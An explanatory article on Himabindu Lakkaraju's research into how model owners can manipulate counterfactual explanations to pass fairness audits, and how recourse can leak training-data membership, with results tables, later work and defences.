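# Himabindu Lakkaraju on manipulable counterfactual explanations and the privacy risks of recourse

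## What counterfactual explanations are and why Lakkaraju tested them

A counterfactual explanation tells someone rejected by an automated system what would have had to be different for the system to decide in their favour. In the standard example, a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the bank tells them that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell used this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed such statements as a way to explain automated decisions under European data protection law without disclosing the model's internal workings.

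Himabindu Lakkaraju, a computer scientist at Harvard University, co-wrote two papers on what can go wrong with counterfactual explanations. The first, from 2021, showed that the owner of a model can train it to look fair to an auditor who relies on these explanations. The second, from 2023, showed that the explanations can reveal whose records the owner used to train the model. Both results depend on how software finds the change it recommends and how it measures the size of that change.

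### Recourse and its cost

The model's input is a record of the applicant, a row of numbers for features such as income, debts and age. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of that record, close to the original, that would receive a favourable decision from the model. The recourse is the set of changes that turns the original record into the counterfactual, here £15,000 more in annual income. The cost of recourse is the distance between the two records, which researchers use as a rough stand-in for the effort the person would have to make. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) call their own distance function ad hoc and say that this is general practice, because the real effort is hard to compute.

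Counterfactual explanations are attractive because the applicant does not need to know how the model works. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three features, and even that network had 941 adjustable weights, which nobody could usefully explain to a layperson. A counterfactual leaves out the weights. But it describes only what the model would do if the named features changed and every other feature stayed the same. In practice, a pay rise might also change other parts of the applicant's record, and the advice holds only while the bank keeps the same model.

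There is rarely just one counterfactual to give. Altmeyer (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, points out that with any conventional classifier infinitely many changed records would bring the same person a favourable decision. The software needs a rule for choosing among them. Wachter and colleagues proposed taking the nearest, and wrote the rule as an objective, a quantity that the software tries to make as small as possible:

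$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \, (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's record and $x'$ is a candidate for the counterfactual. The model's output for the candidate is $f(x')$, which for a loan is a probability of approval between 0 and 1, and $y'$ is the output the applicant wants, here 1. The first term penalises missing that target. It is zero when the output equals the target and grows quickly as the output falls short. The second term, $d(x, x')$, is the candidate's distance from the original record, and it discourages needlessly large changes. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much a miss matters relative to distance. In practice, the software finds the best candidate for a modest weight and raises the weight if the output is still too low for approval. Slack and colleagues start most of their searches with a weight of 1 and double it until the output passes the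 approval threshold of 0.5.

For the distance, Wachter and colleagues add up the changes to all the features, after dividing each change by the amount that the feature typically varies between people:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, which is the median of the gaps between each person's value and the median value. Suppose it is £10,000 for income and 1 for the number of credit cards. A pay rise of £15,000 then counts as a change of 1.5, and closing two cards counts as a change of 2. If either would secure the loan, the software recommends the pay rise, although most people would find it far easier to close the cards. Adding up absolute changes also tends to leave most features untouched, which keeps the advice short.

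The changes a counterfactual explanation recommends depend heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues used their law-school network to find changes that would bring a student's predicted grade to the average. When they measured distance without scaling the features, one counterfactual raised a student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. When they scaled each feature by its spread, the counterfactual for the same student was a grade average of 2.9 and an entrance exam score of 34.1, up from 18.3. The objective also doesn't rule out advice to become younger or change ethnicity, so designers of recourse software usually limit the search to features that the person can influence.

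Without such a restriction, the nearest counterfactual lies just across the decision boundary, which separates the records the model approves from those it refuses. The cost of recourse then measures the applicant's distance from that boundary rather than effort, and this second meaning is the one that matters for privacy.

### How the software searches

Lakkaraju's two papers test six search methods between them, and only the original, Wachter's, appears in both. It uses gradients. The software takes a candidate, calculates how a small change in each feature would affect the objective, shifts the candidate in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeats. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2023), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, call this method SCFE.

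The 2021 paper also tests three related methods. A sparse variant keeps the gradient search but measures distance by combining absolute and squared changes. DiCE searches for several counterfactuals at once and favours ones that differ from each other, so that the applicant has several options. Slack and colleagues had it produce four and kept the closest. Prototype-guided search also pulls the counterfactual towards the nearest record that the model already approves, so that it resembles a real successful applicant.

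The two methods added in the 2023 paper work differently. Growing spheres, or GS, draws random records from an ever wider region around the applicant until the model approves one. C-CHVAE uses a generative model that compresses a record into a few numbers and can expand such numbers back into a full record. C-CHVAE searches the compressed space near the applicant's position, then expands what it finds. Because the generative model was trained on real records, the result should describe a plausible person.

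Slack and colleagues describe Wachter's search, the sparse variant, DiCE and the prototype method as hill-climbing, because they all begin at a starting point and improve a counterfactual step by step, in this case by minimising an objective. Such a search may not find the smallest change, because it uses only the slope at the current candidate and stops where every small step would raise the objective. If the objective has several local minima, the search can easily stop at one that isn't the lowest.

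Suppose the bank's model would approve the £30,000 applicant either at an income of £45,000 or after the repayment of £2,000 of debt. The probability of approval rises steadily with income, but does not change with repayments until nearly all of the £2,000 is repaid. At the applicant's current record, there is therefore a slope along income and none along debt. The search follows the slope to £45,000 and stops. The model would approve that record, so the advice is correct, but repaying the debt would have been much cheaper.

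How often this happens depends on the model. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that for a linear model the objective has a single minimum, which a formula gives directly. For a neural network, nothing guarantees that the search ends near the best answer. Wachter and colleagues knew that local minima were a concern, so they ran the search from several random starting points and kept the best result. But searches commonly start at the applicant's own record, and the result can then depend on exactly where that record lies. In their own experiments, Slack and colleagues found that the search sometimes stuck at its starting point and returned nothing usable, so they had to switch to another optimiser. The 2021 manipulation exploits the fact that two nearly identical applicants can end up at different minima and get very different advice.

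The other two methods do not guarantee the smallest change either. Random sampling can miss it. C-CHVAE is designed to give up some closeness because it looks for records that resemble those of typical approved applicants, which are usually further from the refused applicant's record. Altmeyer regards this trade-off as inevitable.

### Applicants and auditors

The obvious user of a counterfactual explanation is an applicant who has been refused. Wachter and colleagues had that person in mind when they wrote that an explanation should help the recipient understand the decision, give grounds to contest it, and show what to change for next time. If the search for a counterfactual stops at a local minimum that requires a larger change than necessary, the applicant can spend months saving money unnecessarily.

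Auditors also use counterfactuals to compare groups. To check whether a lending model treats women and men alike, an auditor can compute a counterfactual for every refused applicant and compare the average size of the change each group would need for approval. If refused men typically need smaller changes than refused women, the model favours men in a way that a comparison of approval rates could miss. Slack and colleagues credit Berk Ustun and colleagues with demonstrating such gaps in 2019. Later researchers turned the comparison into a test of fairness, and others proposed training models to close the gap.

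Wachter and colleagues, who invented the method, were more cautious about using it to look for discrimination. In their law-school experiment, once they had restricted the race feature to its two permitted values, every counterfactual for a Black student changed the student's race to white, which is good evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depends. They expected large-scale statistics to reveal systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions could. Comparing the average size of the changes each group needs partly addresses their concern, since it is a kind of statistical test. However, each figure in the average comes from a search that may have missed the smallest change, and the auditor sees only what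 the search returned.

### Lakkaraju's line of research

Lakkaraju is an assistant professor at Harvard Business School and an affiliate in computer science, according to *Hima Lakkaraju*, a directory entry from Harvard's engineering school, SEAS. Lakkaraju lists how to make models and their interpretations "robust to adversarial and privacy attacks" among the main questions of this research. The 2021 paper addresses the adversarial part of that question, and the 2023 paper addresses the privacy part.

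Before testing counterfactual explanations, Lakkaraju co-wrote *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) with Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard, Emily Jia and Sameer Singh. The paper attacked the two best-known methods for ranking how much each feature contributed to a decision. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a person's record, collects the model's decisions on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The weights of that simple model serve as the explanation. SHAP works similarly but is based on game theory. Many of the altered copies look unlike any real person, so a dishonest model owner can train a detector to tell them from real records. The owner can then deploy a model that discriminates against real people but not on records the detector flags as copies.

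*Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, a 2021 workshop paper by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, covers both this attack and the one on counterfactuals. It describes a test on COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants. The researchers built a model that judged real defendants purely by race but used such a detector to switch to one or two meaningless decoy features on the copies. In every case, LIME shifted the importance from race to the decoys. Researchers are still studying how to foil the attack, as in *SHLIME* (2025).

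Counterfactual explanations seemed to avoid this problem. LIME and SHAP explain a simplified substitute for the model, and the attack exploits differences between the two. Altmeyer explains that counterfactual explanations need no substitute, because the software runs the changed record through the model itself. If the model approves that record, the explanation is true. But the approval doesn't establish that the change was the smallest that would work, and a comparison of how much different groups must change assumes that it was.

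Slack and Singh of the University of California, Irvine, wrote the 2021 paper with Hilgard and Lakkaraju of Harvard. They asked whether a model's owner could exploit hill-climbing so that recourse appears equally difficult for two groups while the owner can quietly offer one of them a much easier route. Martin Pawelczyk of the University of Tübingen wrote the 2023 paper with Lakkaraju and Seth Neel of Harvard, whom it marks as equal contributors. They asked whether someone who has a person's record and the recourse computed for it can tell whether that record was in the model's training data.

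## How a model can be trained to pass a fairness audit

The 2021 paper considers a dishonest model owner, such as a bank that wants to make it easier for refused men than for refused women to win approval later. An auditor compares the two groups using ordinary counterfactual software. Slack and colleagues showed that the owner can train a model that appears to offer both groups equally difficult recourse when the auditor runs the software, but offers men much easier recourse when the owner runs it.

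The difference comes from a small, fixed change that the owner makes to a man's record before starting the search. In the paper's illustration, the software first gives a refused man and a refused woman similar advice. When the owner changes the man's age by half a year and reruns the software, the software finds him a much easier route to approval. The altered age only gives the search a different starting point, and the advice is still true. The auditor has no reason to alter anyone's age, so never sees the easier route.

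### Recourse fairness and the owner's aims

The auditor's test is recourse fairness, which requires the average cost of recourse to be about the same in both groups:

$$\left|\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in P}\,[d(x, A(x))] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\,[d(x, A(x))] \,\right| \le \tau$$

$P$ is the set of refused people in the protected group (a historically disadvantaged group, such as women), and $F$ is the set of refused people in the favoured group. $A(x)$ is the counterfactual that the search method returns for record $x$, $d$ is the distance between $x$ and $A(x)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. The threshold $\tau$ is the largest gap the auditor will accept. Slack and colleagues do not set its value, so whether a model passes depends on how strict the auditor is.

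The owner's training has several aims. The model should predict accurately, and the average cost of recourse should be equal for the two groups when the search starts from unaltered records. When the owner adds the shift to the favoured group's records, that group's cost of recourse should be much lower. The shift is the same for everyone in the favoured group, and it should be small but bring their records close to approval.

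The same model can produce both equal and unequal recourse costs because a hill-climbing search can end at different local minima from different starting points. The owner can shape the model so that searches from true records end far away and searches from shifted records end nearby. This would not work if the search always found the nearest approved record, because the search from a man's true record would already return the smallest change, and no shift could uncover a smaller one.

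A toy example with one feature and invented numbers shows the effect. A man and a woman both have the value 0. The model approves anyone at 10 or above, or at −1 or below. Its score rises as the value increases from 0 or decreases from −0.5, with a low somewhere between those two points. The search moves in whichever direction raises the score and stops at the first value the model approves.

| Search starts at | Search moves | Counterfactual | Cost, measured from the true value of 0 |
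|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true record) | right | 10 | 10 |
| −0.5 (shifted record) | left | −1 | 1 |

The auditor starts every search at 0, finds a cost of 10 for both applicants, and reports no gap. The bank starts the man's search at −0.5 and tells him to move to −1. In this example the model would approve the woman at −1 too, but nobody tells her, so the discrimination is only in the advice. Slack and colleagues report costs after the shift only for the favoured group, so their results do not show whether the same shift would also have found low-cost recourse for the protected group.

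### Results on crime and credit data

Slack and colleagues tested the manipulation on two public datasets. Communities and Crime describes American communities by 99 numerical features, which a model uses to predict whether a community has violent crime. The protected group was majority-Black communities, and the favourable decision was a prediction of low risk. German Credit covers about 1,000 loan applicants, with women as the protected group, and the search could change seven features. For each dataset, they trained one neural network against each of the four hill-climbing methods, plus an unmodified network. They measured the results on records held out of training.

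These are the average costs of recourse on Communities and Crime:

| Search method | Model | Protected group | Favoured group | Favoured group after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | unmodified | 22.70 | 19.11 | 21.39 |
| Wachter | manipulated | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 |
| Sparse variant | unmodified | 30.75 | 27.33 | 30.72 |
| Sparse variant | manipulated | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 |
| Prototypes | unmodified | 23.05 | 19.21 | 22.11 |
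| Prototypes | manipulated | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 |
| DiCE | unmodified | 36.31 | 11.90 | 11.50 |
| DiCE | manipulated | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 |

With Wachter's search, an auditor of the manipulated model would see almost identical costs for the two groups, 35.68 and 35.31. After the shift, the favoured group's cost falls to 1.76, a 20.1-fold reduction. The shift is tiny, with changes across all the features adding up to 0.80 of a standard deviation. With the other three methods, the cost fell by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5. Slack and colleagues suggest that Wachter's search is the easiest to exploit because its objective is the simplest. With DiCE, the auditor would still see a gap of about 7 between the groups. A strict auditor might reject that, although the unmodified model's gap was more than three times as large.

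The manipulation made recourse look equal by raising its visible cost for both groups. With Wachter's search, the cost rose by 57% for the protected group, from 22.70 under the unmodified model, and by 85% for the favoured group, from 19.11. The favoured group could avoid the increase through the shift, but the protected group was left with harder recourse than the unmodified model would have offered.

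The published ratios use the manipulated model's inflated costs as their baseline, so they overstate the cuts relative to the unmodified model. Compared with the unmodified model, the favoured group's cost after the shift was about 11 times lower with Wachter's search and 2.3 times lower with prototypes, but only 1.2 times lower with the sparse variant and DiCE. In those last two cases, the favoured group gained little, and the manipulation mostly raised the protected group's cost of recourse and hid the resulting gap.

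An auditor would have had trouble spotting the manipulated models by other means. Their accuracy was between 77.9% and 81.1%, compared with 81.2% for the unmodified model. The counterfactuals also looked plausible. When Slack and colleagues compared them with real approved records, the ones found after the shift were outliers least often.

On German Credit, costs fell by a factor of about two. Some of the reported costs for that dataset do not match the reported gaps and ratios, so the exact figures are unreliable. In a further test using DiCE on Adult, an income-prediction dataset of 33,000 people, costs fell by a factor of 2.1.

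### Defences

The researchers tried three defences, mainly with Wachter's search on Communities and Crime. The most effective was adding random noise to the applicant's record before starting the search. This reduced the shift's effect from a 20.1-fold cut in the changes required for recourse to a 1.2-fold cut. The noise in a typical feature was larger than the model owner's whole shift, so searches from true and shifted records began in much the same places. Noise also worked with the sparse variant, where the cut almost vanished, and with prototypes, where the shift increased the changes required. The other two defences were less effective. Starting from the average approved record left a 16.9-fold cut, and starting from a random point left about a fourfold one.

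Adding noise to the search for counterfactuals does not change the model's decisions. Slack and colleagues present lower accuracy as the drawback of noise because the manipulated model in that test was right only 75.3% of the time. That model was trained for manipulation, so an honest owner would have no reason to expect the same loss.

The second defence was to let the search change fewer features. The researchers reduced the number from 99 to 59, ten at a time, and the easy hidden routes disappeared with little effect on accuracy, but applicants had fewer options. The third was to use a smaller model, which is less able to form a distorted decision boundary. With a quarter of the parameters, the advantage of the hidden routes shrank substantially, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. An auditor can add noise without anyone's permission, but the owner, who is the dishonest party in this scenario,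 decides the model's size.

### Whether the owner must know the audit

The owner trains the model against a particular search method, so an auditor might prevent the manipulation by keeping the method secret. Slack and colleagues concede that this may sometimes be possible, but reply that audit tests are often public because those under audit need to know what compliance means. They give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes its standard toxicity tests in detail. They did not test whether a model trained against one search method would also fool another. If it would, secrecy would offer little protection.

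Later work on audits supports their view that a known test is weak. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) studied a platform that gives the auditor different answers from those it gives its users. The auditor tries to catch this by checking whether the answers could have come from a plausible model for the task. The researchers proved that if the platform knows which models the auditor considers plausible, and at least one of them is fair, it can always pass by answering as that model would. They therefore advise auditors to check answers against data the platform has never seen.

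There is also evidence that companies exploit knowledge of a regulator's tests. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, 2026) cite a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. This made its platform look cleaner than it was.

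Godinot and colleagues calculate how few answers a company must falsify to pass a test it knows in advance. Suppose an auditor compares approval rates using 400 records, 200 from each group. Changing one answer moves one group's rate by half a percentage point, so a company can hide an excess gap of one percentage point by changing two answers. They propose making the company provide answers for a much larger set of records and using cryptography to hide which ones count. The company must then falsify many more answers to be confident of passing, and the auditor is more likely to catch it by including test records whose true answers the auditor already knows.

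This protocol would not stop the 2021 manipulation, however. It catches companies that lie to the auditor, but the owner in the 2021 paper does not need to lie, because the manipulated model gives the auditor the same decisions as everyone else. To defeat the manipulation, the auditor would have to hide or vary the search method or its starting points, as the noise defence does.

Slack and colleagues demonstrated the manipulation only on tabular datasets that are small by commercial standards, and only with neural networks, which are flexible enough to fit the function it requires. They left open whether decision trees and rule lists, which are common in high-stakes decisions, are also vulnerable. They documented no case of anyone manipulating a deployed system this way.

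### Changed inputs and changed models

Slack and colleagues called for counterfactuals that stay much the same when the applicant's record changes slightly. Much of the research on "robust" recourse is instead about whether advice remains valid after the owner updates the model. Zhou (2023), in *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguishes the two problems and classes the 2021 manipulation as one of changed inputs. In the toy example, a method designed for changed models might recommend 11 instead of 10 to protect the applicant if the boundary moves, but it would not reveal the easier route at −1.

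*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) introduced ROAR, a method for finding counterfactuals that still work after the model changes. At each step, ROAR finds the small change to the model that would do most to invalidate the current counterfactual, then adjusts the counterfactual to withstand it. The researchers tested ROAR on German Credit data before and after errors were corrected, on small-business loans from different years, and on students from two Portuguese schools. When they replaced a neural network with one trained on the changed data, about half of the counterfactuals from Wachter's search still worked, compared with 72% to 97% of ROAR's. But ROAR's counterfactuals would take 1.3 to 3.3 times as much effort to follow.

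Later tests found larger recommended changes and less consistent robustness. According to *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024), ROAR's average recommendation for a neural network can be longer than the distance between the two most dissimilar people in the dataset, which makes it useless as advice. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, compared six robust methods under eight kinds of model change and found no stable ranking. On a breast cancer dataset, 94% of one method's counterfactuals stayed valid after small random changes to the model's parameters, but only 11% did after the researchers retrained the same network on the same data from a different random start. The most reliable method, RobX, kept at least 99.4% of its counterfactuals valid throughout, but its stricter version required the largest changes from applicants. The benchmark kept the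 applicants' records fixed, so it does not show whether any of the six methods would resist the 2021 manipulation.

Another approach is to train the model so that small changes to a record do not alter its decision. Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, measured how this affects recourse on three datasets. The more resistant they made the model, the more refused applicants had to change to be approved, and the less often a search with limited computing resources found any recourse. At the higher levels of resistance, the average success rate fell to zero. Applicants had to change more because these models give the same decision to a wider range of similar records. The study did not involve dishonest owners, who would have little reason to train their models this way.

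### Manipulation without control of training

The 2021 manipulation requires full control over how the model is trained. Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, showed that an outsider can make recourse harder just by adding records to the training data. These records look realistic but are labelled as refusals where the model would otherwise approve. After retraining, the decision boundary lies further from refused applicants, so they must change more to be approved. The attacker can target everyone, one group or one person.

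The researchers tested the attack on random forests and linear classifiers as well as neural networks. When they targeted everyone, the typical cost of recourse rose in 33 of 36 combinations of dataset, model and search method. The three exceptions all involved FACE, a method that looks for a path through plausible records. Two standard outlier detectors could not reliably identify the added records, although heavier poisoning reduced the models' accuracy. Unlike the 2021 manipulation, poisoning aimed at one group does not hide its effect from an auditor, because it usually widens the gap that a test of recourse fairness measures.

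An owner may not need to tamper with the model. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), Hinns, Goethals and colleagues studied an owner who generates several true counterfactuals for each person and discloses only the convenient ones. In one test on the Adult dataset, the owner claimed to choose whichever counterfactual changed the fewest features, but secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who knew the full stated procedure found nothing wrong in the first ten records. Checking 100 records exposed the deception in eight cases. When the auditor did not know the random settings used in the search, ordinary variation between runs was often larger than the effect of the cherry-picking.

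Hinns and colleagues conclude that detecting cherry-picking afterwards is too unreliable, and that owners should instead have to follow a standardised, reproducible procedure. This would give them less choice among counterfactuals. But a dishonest owner could train a model against a fixed, published search procedure unless it includes a safeguard, such as random noise at the start of each search.

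## How recourse can reveal who was in the training data

Membership inference means trying to work out whether a model was trained on a particular person's record. The harm depends on whose records the dataset holds. *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy* (Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a study that enrolled only people with particular heart conditions. Anyone who learns that a man's record was in the study's data also learns that he has such a condition. Membership in a bank's training data may show only that someone once applied for a loan there.

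The attacks in the 2023 paper by Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel infer whether a refused person was in the training data from how much that person would have to change to be accepted, which roughly measures their distance from the decision boundary. The attacks clearly beat guessing on one of three real datasets and barely beat it on the other two.

### What the attacker knows

Pawelczyk and colleagues describe the problem as a game between a model owner and an attacker. The owner trains a model on records from some population, then tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a refused person from the training data or from the population at large. The owner computes recourse for that person and gives the attacker the person's record and its counterfactual. The attacker must guess which of the two groups the person was picked from.

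Most earlier attacks relied on the model's loss, which measures its error on a record and tends to be lower for training records. To calculate the loss, an attacker needs access to the model and must know the person's true outcome, such as whether they repaid. The attacker in the game needs neither and can work from a single counterfactual, so a bank could not stop the attack by limiting how often each customer can ask for recourse.

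The attacker needs to know how the owner trains models and computes recourse, and must be able to collect similar records. The attacker also already has the person's whole record, so the only thing left to learn is whether it was in the training data.

### Two attacks based on distance

Training adjusts a model until it classifies its training records confidently, which tends to push the decision boundary away from those records but not from others. Li and Zhang (2021), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, also found that training records lie further from the boundary than other records. So if recourse requires a large change to a record, that is a hint that the record was in the training data.

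Pawelczyk and colleagues credit this reasoning to earlier work by Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick, who attacked explanations such as LIME and SHAP. Shokri and colleagues reasoned that when the feature scores for a record vary widely, the model's prediction is probably uncertain, and the record is less likely to have been in the training data.

The simpler of the two recourse attacks flags every record whose distance to its counterfactual is at or above a set threshold. Its weakness is that some people are far from approval under any sensible model. An applicant with no income and heavy debts would need large changes whether or not the bank had trained on their record.

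The other attack corrects for this with shadow models, which the attacker trains on similar data to learn how the owner's model is likely to behave. It has four steps:

1. The attacker collects several fresh datasets that do not include the target's record, and trains a shadow model on each.
2. The attacker computes recourse for the target under every shadow model. The resulting distances show what to expect from a model that never saw this record.
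3. The attacker takes the logarithms of these distances and calculates their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Pawelczyk and colleagues assume that the logarithms follow a normal distribution, so the distances themselves are log-normal.
4. The attacker chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms and flags the target if the real distance is above the matching cut-off, $e^{\mu + z\sigma}$. For a 1% rate, $z$ is about 2.33.

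Suppose the logarithms have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The typical distance is then 1, and the 1% cut-off is $e^{2.33 \times 0.5}$, or about 3.2. If the bank's own recourse for this person has a distance of 4, the attacker flags the record as a training record. A distance of 2.5 is larger than typical but below the cut-off, so the attacker would not flag the record.

A fuller test would also estimate how likely the distance is for a model that did train on the record. The attacker would then have to train a new set of models for every target, which Pawelczyk and colleagues thought would take too much computation. Their version uses the same shadow models for all targets.

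The published pseudocode for this attack swaps the two labels, so a distance above the cut-off is labelled "non-member". In the paper's equation for the threshold attack and its discussion of the results, a large distance indicates a member.

For C-CHVAE, the researchers reversed the rule and flagged unusually small distances. Generative models like the one C-CHVAE uses tend to produce output that is closer to their training records than to other records. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that this tendency sometimes outweighs the effect of training on the boundary. An attacker would need to know in advance which effect is stronger, but could find out by experimenting on shadow models.

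### Results on real data

The researchers used the Adult income dataset, the HELOC dataset of applications for home equity credit, and the Diabetes dataset of hospital records for predicting readmission within 30 days. They took 10,000 records from each, half to train the owner's neural network and half for the attacker's shadow models.

Pawelczyk and colleagues report two main measures. AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, so guessing scores 0.5. The true positive rate is the share of training records the attack correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other records it wrongly flags. They put most weight on the true positive rate when the false positive rate is 1%, where guessing would catch 1% of training records, because an attack that confidently identifies a few people does harm even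 if it fails on everyone else.

| Dataset | Search method | AUC, threshold | AUC, shadow models | Members caught at 1% false positives, threshold | Members caught at 1% false positives, shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | SCFE | 0.497 | 0.499 | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Adult | GS | 0.504 | 0.510 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Adult | C-CHVAE | 0.501 | 0.507 | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| HELOC | SCFE | 0.589 | 0.583 | 1.6% | 1.4% |
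| HELOC | GS | 0.541 | 0.503 | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| HELOC | C-CHVAE | 0.487 | 0.679 | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| Diabetes | SCFE | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Diabetes | GS | 0.500 | 0.505 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

C-CHVAE found no recourse on Diabetes, so that row is missing. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe the results as substantial leakage, but almost all of the evidence from real data comes from HELOC. They give no margins of error, and a difference such as 1.6% against 1% could be chance. The growing spheres result on HELOC illustrates their argument for looking at low false positive rates. The shadow-model attack had an AUC of 0.503, close to useless on average, but caught 3.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

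In the best result, the attack flags 5.1% of members and 1% of non-members. How much an attacker learns from a flag depends on how common members are among the people tested. If the attacker tests 10,000 people and half are members, the attack flags about 255 members and 50 others, so 84% of those flagged were in the training data. If only 1% are members, it flags about 5 members and 99 others, so only 5% of those flagged were in the data. The attack is therefore dangerous mainly when the attacker already has good reason to suspect that someone was in the data.

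### Overfitting and the number of features

Membership inference usually works best on an overfitted model, which performs much better on its training records than on new ones. The HELOC network was an extreme case, with 100% accuracy on its training records and 67% on others. A careful lender would notice such a gap before using the model.

But overfitting alone does not explain the results. The Diabetes network had an even wider gap between its accuracy on training data (91%) and on new records (53%), yet the attacks on it were about as accurate as guessing.

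To look for other causes, Pawelczyk and colleagues ran the attacks on artificial data with Wachter's search. They began with logistic regression, a linear model, so local minima could not distort the distances. They trained it on 5,000 records and raised the number of features from 100 to 7,000. As they added features, the training records moved further from the boundary than the other records did, and the attacks improved. The shadow-model attack beat attacks that use the model's loss, although simple thresholds on loss or distance overtook it once there were as many features as training records.

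With neural networks, the researchers could vary the size of the model separately from the number of features. Larger networks were no easier to attack on data with 50 features, but much easier to attack with shadow models on data with 150. All the networks fitted their training data perfectly, but accuracy on new records was 91% to 92% with 150 features and 86% to 88% with 50. The large networks with more features were therefore more exposed, despite a smaller gap in accuracy between training data and new records.

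The real datasets had at most 42 features, which Pawelczyk and colleagues give as one reason for the weaker results on them. They also suggest that the search may have stopped at local minima. But the number of features cannot explain why HELOC, with 23 features, leaked more than Diabetes, with 42.

### Later tests

Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, reran the shadow-model attack with four ways of generating counterfactuals. On Adult, HELOC and a newer census dataset, the attack's AUC was between 0.47 and 0.51, no better than guessing. On Compas, the smallest of their datasets, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. With Wachter's search on HELOC, the AUC was 0.47, compared with the 0.58 that Pawelczyk and colleagues had found. Babaei, Wang and colleagues did not report how well their models fitted the training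 data, so it is unclear whether less overfitting explains the difference. They also didn't test C-CHVAE, which had produced the strongest result in 2023.

Their description of the attack repeats the reversed labels from the 2023 pseudocode. If their code has the same error, the correct AUCs are 1 minus the reported ones. The HELOC figures would then be 0.52 to 0.53, still close to guessing, but the best Compas result would fall from 0.65 to 0.35, which would mean that members in Compas tended to have smaller distances than non-members.

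Babaei and colleagues also built an attack that needs no access to the model and no recourse for the target. The attacker collects counterfactuals that the model's owner has issued to many other people and checks whether the target's record is suspiciously close to them. The idea comes from research on synthetic data, where artificial records can too closely resemble the real records used to generate them. The attack combines six such checks, some of which compare the counterfactuals with a reference set of 500 similar records.

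This attack did better than the distance attack in nearly every test, but its AUC was 0.60 to 0.69 on Compas and only 0.49 to 0.53 on the other datasets. Part of the success on Compas may come from how the researchers chose the records to test. They excluded any non-member whose record was identical to a training record. Compas has only eight features, so many people share the same values, and the remaining non-members would tend to have unusual profiles. An attack could then score well by recognising common profiles, without detecting anything about training.

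Babaei and colleagues conclude that realistic counterfactuals leak more. On HELOC, their attack did best when the counterfactuals were actual training records, which fits that conclusion. On Compas, however, the highest AUC came from Wachter's search, which does not require counterfactuals to be realistic.

*Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) studied a stronger attacker, who can query an online service repeatedly and receives both predictions and counterfactuals. On a dataset of brainwave (EEG) readings, the attack's accuracy rose from 58% without counterfactuals to 77% with them. Precision, the share of flagged records that really were training records, hardly changed, from 70% to 71%, so the attack improved mostly by flagging more of the training records. Some of the other reported accuracies are far below 50%, and Ezzeddine and colleagues do not state what share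 of the tested records were training records, so it is hard to tell how much better than guessing the attack was.

Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) showed in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* that an attacker with many queries can also steal the model by training a copy on its predictions and counterfactuals. The counterfactuals are especially informative because they tend to lie near the decision boundary.

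Pawelczyk and colleagues were probably not the first to use recourse for membership inference, though they believed they were. Babaei and colleagues cite a 2021 article by Aditya Kuppa and Nhien-An Le-Khac among earlier privacy attacks on counterfactuals. In a 2022 master's thesis, *Privacy-preserving counterfactual explanations to help humans contest AI-based decisions*, Nelson also asked how easily an attacker could infer membership from counterfactuals.

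### When the counterfactual is a real person's record

Some software returns the record of a real person whom the model approves instead of constructing a counterfactual. DiCE has an option to do this, and according to Müssener and colleagues, owners usually choose it so that the advice is realistic. An attacker can then submit an invented applicant and receive a training record without using statistics. To check whether a particular person is in the data, the attacker submits that person's record, then submits each counterfactual that comes back. If the person's record appears among the new answers, it was in the training data.

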